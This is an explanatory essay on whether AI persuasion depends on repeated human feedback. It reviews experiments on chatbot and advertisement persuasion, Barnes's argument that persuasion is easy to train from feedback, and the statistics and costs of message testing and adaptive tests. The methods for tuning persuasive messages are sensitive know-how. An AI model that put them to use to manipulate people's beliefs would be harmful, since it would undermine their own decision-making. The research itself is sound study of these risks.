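# Does automated AI persuasion need repeated human feedback to work?

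## What would it mean for AI persuasion to need human feedback?

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system to change what people believe or do. The system is usually a large language model, a program that learns from text to predict which words come next, and it may persuade through leaflets, advertisements, headlines or chatbot conversations. People who write persuasive messages usually find out what works by testing versions on an audience, which takes time and money. If AI systems also depend on audiences, the supply of people willing to react to their output limits how persuasive they can become. Otherwise, a system could write and improve its appeals without human feedback.

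The question became prominent in October 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forecast in a post that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which shows 3.7 million views, and Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported it for Fox News as a warning. Altman did not explain in the post how AI would become more persuasive than people, or who it would practise on. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he was more worried about AI persuading people accidentally than about an intentional takeover.

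El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's own decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. Most experiments measure how much people were persuaded, but not which of the two persuaded them.

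### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

A persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion or behaviour between people who received a message and a comparison group who did not. Researchers have to assign people to the two groups at random. Otherwise, the readers of an appeal for better buses would mostly be people who already liked buses, and researchers would mistake their existing opinions for an effect of the appeal. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so any later difference larger than sampling noise comes from the message.

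Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, worked this way with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after either talking with a chatbot that argued for a set position or, in the control group, having no persuasive conversation. The effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it was 8.62 pp. A gap of that size could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 8.62% of people changed sides.

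Figures from different experiments are comparable only if their control groups are similar. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), the control group read neutral text. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the control group read information cards that already favoured one option, so the results show only how much more the chatbot persuaded people than the cards did. The units can also differ. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity, so one percentage point is one extra penny per person.

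### Where people's reactions enter

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. They first train it on a very large body of general text, often hundreds of billions of words or more. In the second stage, called post-training, they shape how it behaves by training it on examples of good answers and adjusting it towards answers that people or automatic graders score highly. A user directs the finished model with a prompt, a written instruction such as "persuade this person to vote yes".

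Human feedback is any record of how real people reacted to persuasive content that is used to choose or change later content, or to train a model. It can enter the process at five points. Suppose a town will vote on Measure B, a small sales tax to keep its buses running after 8 p.m., and the yes campaign wants an AI to write its appeal.

1. The human writing that the model learned from. General text includes old leaflets, fundraising letters, speeches and advertising manuals. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, put persuasive training text first in their list of reasons why such models might persuade. A model that drafts a Measure B leaflet has many earlier transit leaflets to imitate, and the authors of some of those had tested them.

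2. The ratings that developers use in general post-training. People compared pairs of answers to everyday requests and marked the one they preferred. None of them read about Measure B, and nobody asked whether an answer had changed their mind. The leaflet still comes out clear and friendly, because raters liked clear and friendly answers.

3. Recorded outcomes of earlier persuasion. Suppose a consulting firm holds results from forty transit campaigns, with voters' support before and after they read each leaflet. The firm can train a model on those records directly. Or it can train a reward model, which scores new text by how well people would probably respond, and let the scores pick among drafts. No voter in this town has seen anything yet.

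4. Tests of the particular message. The campaign has three drafts, one about night-shift nurses, one about traffic and one about the cost per household. It shows each to several hundred randomly chosen residents, asks how they would vote, and prints the winner. This is message testing (an A/B test, when there are two versions). A leaflet that skips this step is an untested message, whatever its author learned earlier.

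5. The listener's replies during a conversation. A resident opens the campaign's chatbot and writes that she never takes the bus. The chatbot drops the timetable and turns to parking. El-Sayed and colleagues give this adjustment in real time as one reason why generative AI carries a new kind of persuasion risk, and a printed leaflet cannot do it.

Practically every chatbot on the market is trained on human writing and general ratings, so experiments with ordinary chatbots can't show what a system would do without any trace of people's reactions. Both sources fit the definition of feedback only loosely, because a leaflet in the training text doesn't record how readers reacted to it, and raters judge all kinds of answers, few of which try to persuade. They may still matter. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training,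 and the newer one was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so ratings are only one possible cause.

The remaining points of entry differ in how often the feedback has to be collected. A firm collects recorded outcomes once and can reuse them across many campaigns, at least until they become outdated. Message testing needs a fresh audience for every new message. Replies require no extra collection, but they come only from people who are willing to talk. A need for *repeated* human feedback is therefore mostly a need for message testing, or for new records when the old ones no longer fit the audience.

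### Why feedback might matter so much

Two years before Altman's post, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) argued in *Risks from AI persuasion*, drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, that persuasion suits machine learning because attempts are short and feedback is plentiful. Training by trial and error works best when the system gets many attempts and each ends soon enough for the trainer to tell which behaviour led to success. Running a company is a poor fit because results take a long time and attempts are few. A persuasive chat lasts minutes, and the developer can ask for the listener's opinion as soon as it ends.

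Barnes suggested getting this training signal from A/B tests of advertisements and other short interactions, or from paid raters who chat with the system and then report what they think. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats. The reward model in the 2025 experiments learned from 56,283 conversations, less than a five-hundredth of that number. A developer can also start by training the model to imitate skilled human persuaders. Barnes concluded that persuasive AI might arrive well before AI that can plan over months. She gave a 15% chance that "highly competent" persuasion would come at least a year earlier, and a 30% chance for each of two milder forms, a persuasive companion and a trusted assistant. She called these numbers very made-up.

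She also saw a weakness in the signal, because what people report right after a conversation may not be what they believe, and it may not last. Data on lasting change are harder to collect in bulk. Later evidence supports the worry about duration. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their 2026 study's participants five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, though the AI was still ahead of the human persuaders by 1.5 pp. The immediate ratings had greatly overstated the lasting change in opinion, but they had correctly ranked the AI above the humans, and correct ranking is most of what a training signal has to provide.

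If feedback is what makes persuasion trainable, as Barnes argues, then a lack of feedback limits how persuasive a model can become. A model can learn from general text what people believe and how they argue, but it can learn much less about how a particular sentence would affect a particular listener. A persuader learns that by saying the sentence and watching the response. A campaign without access to a panel of voters, or a fraudster with a single target, would have to rely on what the model had already learned.

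A shortage of human feedback limits AI persuasion less if AI can persuade well by other means. Jones and Bergen list several advantages that don't depend on listeners' reactions, including breadth of information, speed and low cost. They also cite an experiment in which language models' judgements of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with people's. If AI judges or simulated audiences can replace real ones, the shortage matters much less.

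### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"AI persuasion needs human feedback" can mean that AI cannot persuade without message testing, that it cannot improve without new human data, or that it cannot far exceed the best human persuaders without such data. The last two claims are about becoming more persuasive, so they could be true even if untested messages work well. A system might persuade competently from the start and then not improve.

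The claim that AI messages must be tested on people before they can persuade is the easiest to refute. One sound experiment would be enough if it showed that an untested message changed people's opinions relative to a randomly assigned comparison group. The cleanest test would use a fixed text, because in a conversation the AI gets feedback from the listener's replies. A single null result would be weak evidence for the claim, because the message might have been bad.

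To refute the claim about improvement, a researcher would have to change a system without using any new human reactions, randomly assign people to the old or new version, and find that the new one persuades better. Dalmiere and colleagues' design, with separate groups for successive training stages of one model, suits this test, but their persuasion training drew on human data. People may also disagree about what counts as new data. Among models with identical post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effects rose by 1.83 pp for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model on general text. The larger models got no extra records of persuasion in post-training, so this is improvement without feedback by the definition given above. Someone who counts all human writing as human data will reject that conclusion, since several of the larger models were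 also trained on more text.

Altman's forecast conflicts with the claim about exceeding the best humans, and evidence on this claim has to meet more conditions. The human persuaders must be very good and have a reason to try. The AI must have had no message testing and no training on recorded outcomes, and it must win by a wide margin. Barnes treated what the most charismatic people could achieve, with plenty of data on their target and plenty of time, as a lower bound on what is possible. The 2026 experiments come closer to these conditions than a comparison with ordinary survey-takers would. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, who had cash prizes and paid preparation, and the AI was more persuasive by 4.6 percentage points. The debaters' own effect was 8.3 points, so the AI's effect was about one and a half times as large, though whether that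 counts as "far" beyond them is partly a matter of judgment.

The AI also drew on human feedback, through its prompt. Nobody had tested its particular messages, but the researchers had instructed it to argue with facts and evidence because that strategy had been the most effective of eight in the 2025 experiments. In those experiments, this instruction produced an effect of 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. If the difference were the same in 2026, which is uncertain because the models were newer and the issues were different, choosing the strategy based on people's past reactions would account for roughly half of the AI's lead over the debaters.

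## Why do human persuaders test their messages?

An experienced consultant could read the Measure B campaign's three drafts and choose one over coffee. A test takes longer and costs more, so it makes sense only if the consultant would often choose wrongly and the mistake would cost votes. The argument for testing goes like this:

1. Messages differ in how much they persuade.
2. Nobody can foresee which message will persuade most.
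3. So a campaign that tries its messages on people and keeps the best will win more support than one that trusts its judgment.

The conclusion also assumes that the message that wins the test will still be the best one when the campaign uses it. An untested message may still work. A campaign that picks a draft at random can expect the average effect of its drafts, and the benefit of testing is any improvement over that average.

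### How much do messages differ?

The largest body of evidence comes from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the US. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses every experiment the company ran on video advertisements for or against candidates in the 2018 and 2020 elections. The 146 experiments tested 617 advertisements by 51 campaigns on over 500,000 respondents. Campaigns could not choose which results the researchers saw, so the data include failures that campaigns might have withheld.

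In each experiment, Swayable recruited people online and randomly assigned them to watch either one of the campaign's advertisements or a public service announcement on an unrelated topic, such as texting while driving. Viewers then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0 to 100. The results were similar when the researchers converted the ratings into votes for one side or the other.

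Measured effects vary more than true effects do, because each group of viewers is a different sample of people. To find the spread of true effects, the researchers subtracted the variation that sampling alone would produce. For example, if the measured effects have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and sampling alone would produce one of 2 points, the true spread (written τ) is √(2.5² − 2²), or 1.5 points, because squared standard deviations add up.

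| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Spread of effects (τ) | Best of three after a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, offices below president | 2.3 pp | 1.5 pp | 3.6 pp |
| 2020, offices below president | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp | 1.6 pp |
| 2020, president | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp | 1.1 pp |

The averages and spreads come from Hewitt and colleagues. The last column assumes that the true effects form a bell curve, which puts the best of three drafts 0.85 spreads above the average. These figures are upper limits, because real tests have sampling noise and sometimes pick the wrong draft.

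Across the three sets of elections, the spread averaged 51% of the mean effect. If the effects followed a bell curve, about one advertisement in six would beat the average by at least that much. The differences are tiny in absolute terms, a fraction of a point in the 2020 presidential race, but they add up when a campaign shows its advertisement to millions of people. The spread was similar when the researchers compared only advertisements within the same experiment, so it doesn't come from mixing easy races with hard ones.

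These figures have several limits. All the advertisers were on the left. People saw the advertisements in a survey, where they had to pay more attention than they would at home, and gave their ratings immediately afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field, and they assume that averages and spreads shrink in the same proportion, which nobody has tested directly. The 2018 averages are less reliable than the others because people who saw the public service announcement were more likely to skip questions or answer "no opinion". This matters less for the spread, which comes from comparing advertisements with one another. Four of the authors have a financial interest in Swayable, though the others analysed the raw data independently.

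An earlier set of experiments seems to contradict the claim that messages differ in their effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments, run on 34,000 people from March until election day. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 pp, close to the 0.8 pp in the 2020 presidential race. Attacks worked about as well as positive advertisements, and Democrats responded about as much as Republicans. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that all the advertisements had the same effect on vote choice (p = 0.07).

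If that hypothesis were true, message testing would be worthless. The winning draft would be the one that happened to get the most receptive test sample, and it would persuade people no better than the other drafts once the campaign used it. The campaign would do better to skip the test and spend the money showing any of its drafts to more people.

But failing to detect differences is weak evidence that there are none, because most of the weekly experiments had a few hundred people per group, too few to measure a half-point difference. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation across experiments was 2 points for vote choice, nearly three times the average effect. At face value, that would make testing very valuable, but their data are compatible with both a large spread and none at all. With the numbers as corrected in *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, one of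 their four tests for differences between effects did find some, in how favourably people rated the candidates. Swayable's archive has over twelve times as many advertisements, so its estimate deserves more weight. Coppock is an author of both papers. Taken together, they most plausibly show that presidential advertisements differ slightly in their effects, and that testing is less useful in a presidential race than in races further down the ballot.

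Messages may differ more in their effects outside elections. Hewitt and colleagues cite an experiment on 22 messages promoting flu vaccination, whose effects ranged from 1 to 3 percentage points. Poynter (2015), a journalism institute, reported on 10,000 headline tests that the analytics company Chartbeat ran for more than 100 publishers. When publishers tested two headlines, the winner did about 25% better. When they tested six, the winner did 2.6 times better than the average. These margins are probably too high if Chartbeat used the same readers to choose the winner and to score it, because a headline that won partly by chance would look better than it is.

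### Can anyone foresee which message will work?

Campaigners and academics have many theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues collected the popular ones from research papers and from Swayable's meetings with its clients. Student assistants rated the advertisements on features such as negative tone, use of facts, emotion, who delivers the message, how polished it looks and how pushy it is. The researchers checked whether advertisements with more of a feature had larger effects, and whether this held in each set of elections.

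Only one of 39 such checks produced a consistent, statistically significant result. In that check, pushier advertisements did more to improve viewers' opinion of the candidate in both sets of 2020 elections (the assistants had not rated pushiness in 2018). The same pattern did not appear for vote choice. Features that went with larger effects in 2018 did not do so in 2020.

This standard is demanding because a weak but real pattern can easily miss statistical significance in one of the sets of elections. Within a single set, the main features together accounted for between 0 and 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice. The upper end of that range is not negligible, but the researchers fitted those patterns after the results were in. A campaign would need to know the pattern before its election, and the 2018 patterns would have misled anyone who relied on them in 2020.

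A good campaigner may notice things that a list of features leaves out. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether campaigners could predict the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues. Each message was a couple of sentences long. One, from the Marijuana Policy Project, argued that legalisation would free government money for testing rape kits and for mental health counselling, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*. The researchers first measured each message's effect on people's opinions in a survey experiment with 67,215 responses. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. The practitioners made 22,763 predictions, about 15 each, and the public made 63,442, about three each.

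The practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance. The public, unlike the practitioners, expected much larger effects than the messages had, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully better than the public. Cosmos reports that 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped to develop political messages. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on the issue did no better.

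The measured effects were noisy, with at most about 390 responses per message on average, so even someone who knew every true effect would disagree with some of the measured rankings. This noise can make forecasters look less skilled than they are, but it doesn't as easily explain why the experts did no better than the public. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* reports, from an interview with Broockman, that the experts' predictions did not agree with each other either. If the experts had shared beliefs about which messages work, even mistaken ones, their predictions should have agreed more.

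Forecasters have done somewhat better in other studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were both more accurate than laypeople, though every group overestimated the effects. In *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024) found that practitioners were better at identifying which ways of strengthening support for democracy worked best, while academics were better at identifying which worked worst. In commercial web design, GoodUI's *Beyond Opinions About Opinions* analysed 70,149 guesses about which of two versions had won an A/B test, and about 59% were right.

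So people can predict to some extent which message will work better, at least outside campaign messages. If guesses and true effects both follow bell curves, choosing between two messages with 59% accuracy achieves about 28% of the gain from a perfect test, and 75% accuracy achieves about 71%. A web designer with ordinary intuitions would therefore miss most of the gain, and a campaigner who is barely better than chance would miss nearly all of it.

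Asking more people isn't a reliable fix, because averaging many guesses only cancels errors that people make independently. GoodUI found that accuracy on individual tests ranged from about 13% to 94%, and when only 13% of people guess right, a majority vote is wrong.

### Does poor human foresight mean that the differences are unpredictable?

There is much better evidence that campaigners and their theories predict badly than that nobody can foresee which message will persuade most. The argument for testing infers the second claim from the first, but people may predict badly either because the outcome depends on chance or because they lack the right information or don't know how to use it.

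Test results do not seem to be mostly chance. Coppock and colleagues showed seven of their advertisements in more than one week, and each worked about equally well every time. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed several experiments that tested policy advertisements and retested them six months later. The advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again. Message testing needs this stability, because a test is useless if the winner changes by the following week. But the same stability also makes prediction possible in principle. If one advertisement keeps beating another with new viewers, something about the advertisements and their audience must be causing the difference, and a good enough predictor could learn what it is.

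Campaigners would also miss it for ordinary reasons. Stafford suggests that campaign staff, who tend to be young and very political, mistake what moves them for what moves swing voters. Many also see few test results. Only 53% of the practitioners in the prediction study said they often used rigorous testing, according to *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, a post by Grow Progress, a firm that sells message testing. And a campaigner could run advertisements for thirty years without finding out which were half a point better, because an election produces one result and everything else in the campaign affects it too.

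Broockman and colleagues found that practitioners' experience, expertise and access to information did not meaningfully explain how accurately they predicted, which makes that explanation less convincing. But even a well-informed consultant has seen the results of perhaps a few dozen tests and remembers them imperfectly, so the study doesn't show how well someone would predict after studying thousands.

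The failure of the feature ratings is a bigger problem for the optimistic view because it does not depend on anyone's intuition. Hewitt and colleagues had hundreds of measured effects and still found no rule that worked from one election to the next. They acknowledge that features they didn't measure might work better. A student's rating of how negative an advertisement is leaves out nearly everything else in it, including the wording and the particular accusation.

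But they also give a reason to doubt that any set of features can predict reliably. Voters see an advertisement alongside the rest of the campaign, so its effect may depend on the latest news or on what the opponent said last week. For example, a claim about a candidate's experience might be much more persuasive after an attack on that experience than in a quiet race. A predictor would then need current information about the race as well as the advertisement's text. If it was trained on old elections, somebody might have to collect new reactions to make it accurate again. In that case, good prediction could greatly reduce the need for human feedback without ending it.

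### Which step of the argument could an AI break?

An AI's drafts are unlikely to be so similar in persuasiveness that testing them is pointless. An AI also makes drafts nearly free, and a good test is more useful when there are more drafts to choose from. If the drafts' effects had the same average and spread as those of advertisements in the 2020 elections below president, a perfect test would find one with an effect of 1.6 pp among three drafts, 2.0 pp among ten and 2.5 pp among a hundred. But a single model asked the same thing a hundred times might not produce drafts that vary that much, and testing a hundred drafts would take far more people.

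The claim that nobody can predict the winning message is more open to challenge. A model that could rank new messages by their effects would disprove it, even if the rankings were imperfect. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the gain from choosing messages with a predictor equals the gain from a perfect test multiplied by the correlation between predicted and true effects. A correlation of 0.5 would give a campaign half the benefit of perfect testing without showing any messages to voters. By the same standard, simulated audiences, in which language models play the part of voters, can replace a real panel only to the extent that their reactions correlate with those of real people, however lifelike the individual answers sound.

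Even if all three steps hold, an AI could also make them less important by writing messages that are more persuasive on average. A campaign tests its advertisements to get from 1.2 pp to 1.6 pp. If an AI's untested messages had an average effect of 3 pp, it would beat the tested human advertisement even if it couldn't predict which of its messages was best. There is already some sign of this, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven recent models outperformed actual campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Testing could still improve on an AI's average, as it does for human writers, by an amount that would again depend on how much the AI's messages differ.

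## How many people and how much time does testing take?

People's opinions differ far more than the effects of messages do. One resident might rate their support for Measure B at 10 out of 100 and another at 90, while a good leaflet might raise average support by half a point more than a mediocre one. To measure that half point, the campaign has to question enough residents for their personal differences to average out. The number needed depends on whether the campaign wants to be confident that one leaflet is better or only wants to pick a good one.

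### Telling two messages apart

Suppose the campaign shows each of two leaflets to n people, and individual answers within each group have a standard deviation of σ points. If the campaign repeated the test many times with new people, the measured difference between the groups would vary around the true difference, δ, with a standard deviation of √(2σ²/n). Statisticians call this the standard error. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only 5% of the time if the leaflets were equally good. Researchers also usually want an 80% chance of passing that threshold when the difference is real. For this, δ must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So δ has to equal (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2σ²/n), which rearranges to:

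n per group ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

The campaign needs about 56,500 people per group, or 113,000 for two leaflets, if σ is 30 points and δ is 0.5 pp. The value of σ is an assumption, and the value of δ is about the spread of effects among advertisements in the 2020 races below president. Halving δ quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula squares δ.

The campaign needs far fewer people if it also asks for their opinion before they read the leaflet. It can then compare each answer with where that person started, so a lifelong opponent of taxes no longer lowers the average of whichever group they land in. The variation that remains is σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between people's answers before and after. A correlation of 0.87 cuts the variation from 30 to 15, so the campaign needs only about 14,100 people per group. But the extra question might make some people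 stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

For clicks, the variance σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the click-through rate (CTR), the share of views that lead to a click. To tell a headline with a CTR of 1.0% from one with a CTR of 1.2%, a publisher needs about 43,000 views per headline, calculated by replacing 2σ² with the sum of the two variances. The second headline's CTR is a fifth higher, which is a big improvement, but 43,000 views of each produce only about 430 clicks on the first and 516 on the second.

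Campaigns often run much smaller tests. LCV (2025), an environmental group, tested two advertisements in the New Jersey governor's race, using 850 survey responses. Some respondents saw the group's own advertisement, some saw one by the Republican candidate, and the rest saw neither. The group's advertisement reportedly moved vote choice 3.8 points towards the Democrat, and the Republican's moved it 4.0 points away from her. If the three groups were equal in size and σ was 30, the margin of error on each figure would be nearly 5 points, too large to show that either advertisement worked. With a σ of 15, the margin would be 2.5 points and both effects would be clear. In either case, 850 people are far too few to rank two advertisements that differ by half a point.

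### Choosing the best of several drafts

A campaign that has to print something and has no other reason to prefer one draft should use whichever did best in the test, even if its lead is too small to be statistically significant.

For k drafts whose true effects follow a bell curve with spread τ, the expected gain over picking at random is about:

E[max of k] × τ × τ/√(τ² + s²)

E[max of k] is how many spreads above average the best of k drafts typically is: 0.85 for three drafts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The last factor is the correlation between measured and true effects, which falls towards zero as s, the standard error of each draft's measured effect, grows. The campaign can use a control group to check whether any of the drafts work, but this doesn't change their ranking, because the same control average is subtracted from every draft.

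Hewitt and colleagues analysed tests from the 2020 presidential race in which the spread was 0.3 pp and an average of 717 people saw each advertisement. With ten drafts, a perfect test would gain 0.46 pp. If σ is 30, then s is 30/√717, or 1.12 pp, and the expected gain is only 0.12 pp. If σ is 10, the expected gain is 0.29 pp. Both values of σ are assumptions. The true value may be closer to 10 in presidential races, because party and approval of the president predict much of how people will vote. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted for both where they had the data.

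Testing on 7,170 people could give a campaign between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the benefit of a perfect test, although it would take far more people to show with any confidence that the winner was better than the runner-up.

An AI can write many more than ten drafts, but testing more drafts with a fixed number of people can make the choice of draft worse. The table uses the same spread of 0.3 pp and a price of $2.50 per respondent.

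| Drafts | People per draft | Total people | Cost of respondents | Gain if σ = 10 | Gain if σ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,390 | 7,170 | $18,000 | 0.21 pp | 0.11 pp |
| 10 | 717 | 7,170 | $18,000 | 0.29 pp | 0.12 pp |
| 100 | 72 | 7,170 | $18,000 | 0.19 pp | 0.06 pp |
| 100 | 717 | 71,700 | $179,000 | 0.47 pp | 0.19 pp |

If the campaign splits the same people across a hundred drafts, about 72 see each one, and it chooses mostly by luck. To benefit from the extra drafts, it must either recruit many more people or discard most of the drafts before testing, for example with a model that predicts reactions.

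### Why the winner looks better than it is

The winning draft's measured lead over the average draft is usually larger than its true lead, because sampling noise widens the spread of measured effects to √(τ² + s²). In the ten-draft example with a σ of 30, the winner's measured lead would average 1.8 pp and its true lead only 0.12 pp. If the average draft had an effect of 0.8 pp, the campaign would measure an effect of 2.6 pp for the winner but get only 0.9 pp when it used the message. With a σ of 10, it would measure 1.5 pp and get 1.1 pp.

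The error grows with the number of drafts. The best of a hundred drafts, each tested on 717 people with a σ of 30, would score 2.9 pp above the average draft but truly be only 0.2 pp above it. Reporting the top score from a hundred AI-written messages as the AI's persuasive effect will therefore exaggerate that effect badly, even if every step of the test was sound.

A campaign can correct for this by testing the winner again on new people, or by multiplying the winner's lead over the average by τ²/(τ² + s²). In the ten-draft example, that factor is 7% if σ is 30 and 39% if σ is 10. The campaign needs a good estimate of τ to calculate the factor, and it can't get one from a handful of its own drafts. Hewitt and colleagues found that without an archive as large as theirs, neither scholars nor campaigners could estimate the spread reasonably precisely.

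Campaign groups also publicise their highest scores. *Winning Messages for the Midterms* (2026), a memo to Republican candidates from the conservative American Principles Project, promoted a message about diversity policies and young men. The message had shifted the vote margin by "an incredible 10.6 points" in a test on the Ohio governor's race, one of the highest scores the group had ever registered. The margin is the gap between two candidates, so each voter who switches changes it by two votes, and the shift is equivalent to about 5.3 pp of the vote. That is still more than twice the average effect in any of the three sets of elections in Swayable's archive. The message may well be better than most, but a score singled out for being among the highest of many is very likely to shrink in a repeat test.

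### What is the best way to divide a budget?

Money that a campaign spends on testing can't be spent on airtime. Hewitt and colleagues simulated this trade-off for a typical competitive US Senate campaign. Based on figures from practitioners, they assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make and a survey respondent costs $2.50. Based on earlier research on television, they assumed that airtime for an average advertisement wins one net vote per $200. For each budget, they varied the number of advertisements and respondents, simulated 10,000 tests per scenario, and looked for the combination that won the most votes.

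If advertisements differ as much as those in the archive did, the campaign should spend about 10–13% of its media budget on testing, including the cost of making the extra advertisements. It should spend 13–17% if they differ twice as much, and nothing if they hardly differ. A campaign with $1 million gains 1,581 votes from testing, on top of the 5,000 it would have won by spending everything on airtime. With $5 million, it gains 15,197 on top of 25,000. The percentage gain nearly doubles, from 32% to 61%, because the richer campaign can afford a better test and applies the result to much more airtime. These vote totals rest on the assumption that differences measured in surveys shrink in proportion when the advertisements go on air.

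At the simulation's prices, making an advertisement and showing it to 717 people costs about $16,800, of which $15,000 is production. If an AI made the advertisement for free, the cost would fall to about $1,800, about a ninth of the original, and nearly all of that would go to respondents.

Producing AI ads still costs money, at least for video. Campaigns & Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026), an optimistic trade article, puts entry-level production in the hundreds of dollars. FP1 Strategies, a Republican firm, made a 30-second game-show parody in a day for a small fraction of what filming would have cost, according to Campaigns & Elections' *‘A Parody Tool’*. More ambitious scenes are still expensive. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports an ad maker's estimate that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000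 to generate. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), said AI-generated ads were quicker but not necessarily "pivotal in the way that traditional live ads might be".

Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) describes an August 2024 experiment on 15 short videos and images about abortion, which agencies made with varying amounts of help from AI. AI sometimes saved the agencies time and money, but testing the 15 pieces against a placebo still took 37,867 respondents in 11 battleground states. At $2.50 each, that many respondents would cost about $95,000.

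### Can a test use fewer people by adapting as it goes?

An ordinary test gives every draft the same number of people, even a draft that is plainly failing after the first few hundred. An adaptive test assigns more people to the better drafts as results arrive. Statisticians call these designs bandits, after the problem of a gambler who has to try several slot machines enough times to find the best one, while wasting as few plays as possible on the bad ones.

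Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021), in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, used a common method called Thompson sampling. The researchers divide the first batch of people equally among the versions. After each batch, a program uses all the answers so far to calculate the probability that each version is the best, and assigns the next batch in those proportions. A version with a 60% chance of being best gets about 60% of the next batch, and a version that seems to be doing badly still gets a few people in case its early results were due to chance.

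One experiment tested the wording of ballot measures on 1,000 people, who were recruited online between 21 and 30 June 2018 and paid $1 each. Everyone read one of ten versions of a minimum wage proposal and one of eight versions of a "right-to-work" proposal, which stops employers from requiring workers to join a union. They then said how they would vote on each. Thompson sampling was used to assign versions to 90% of the sample, and simple random assignment was used for the rest.

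One right-to-work version, which began with a promise that nobody would lose "life, liberty or property" without due process, soon pulled ahead. By the end, 721 of the 1,000 people had read it, and it had a 91% chance of being the best. The minimum wage test had no clear winner. Eight of the ten versions had the support of at least 80% of their readers, and the leader had only a 22% chance of being the best. The researchers then simulated adaptive and ordinary tests, assuming that each version's true support was the level they had measured. The adaptive test picked the best right-to-work version 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the ordinary test. For the minimum wage, the figures were 47% and 37%.

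These gains are useful, but they come from an easy case. The versions differed in what the law would do as well as in how it sounded, so support for them probably varied much more than it would among leaflets for a single measure. In another simulation, Offer-Westort and colleagues tested nine options on 1,000 people, with eight of the options having a 10% success rate. When the ninth had a 20% success rate, the adaptive test found it 97% of the time and the ordinary test 91%. When the ninth had an 11% success rate, the adaptive test found it 19% of the time and the ordinary test 18%, compared with 11% for a blind guess. Campaign advertisements are more like the second case, because they typically differ by less than a point.

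Adaptive tests also make effects harder to measure. If a draft scores badly at first by chance, few more people see it, so its score tends to stay too low, while a lucky draft's score falls back towards its true value as many more people see it. The researchers correct for this by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to see the version they saw, which makes the estimates noisier. Changes in the campaign can also distort the results. If a candidate becomes less popular during the test, the leading advertisement may seem to be getting worse when it isn't.

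A campaign can get most of the benefit without constantly updating its test. In the researchers' simulations of tests with a control group, precision improved most between one batch and two. A campaign could test all its drafts against a control on half its sample, then use the other half to compare only the best-performing draft with the control and measure its effect more precisely.

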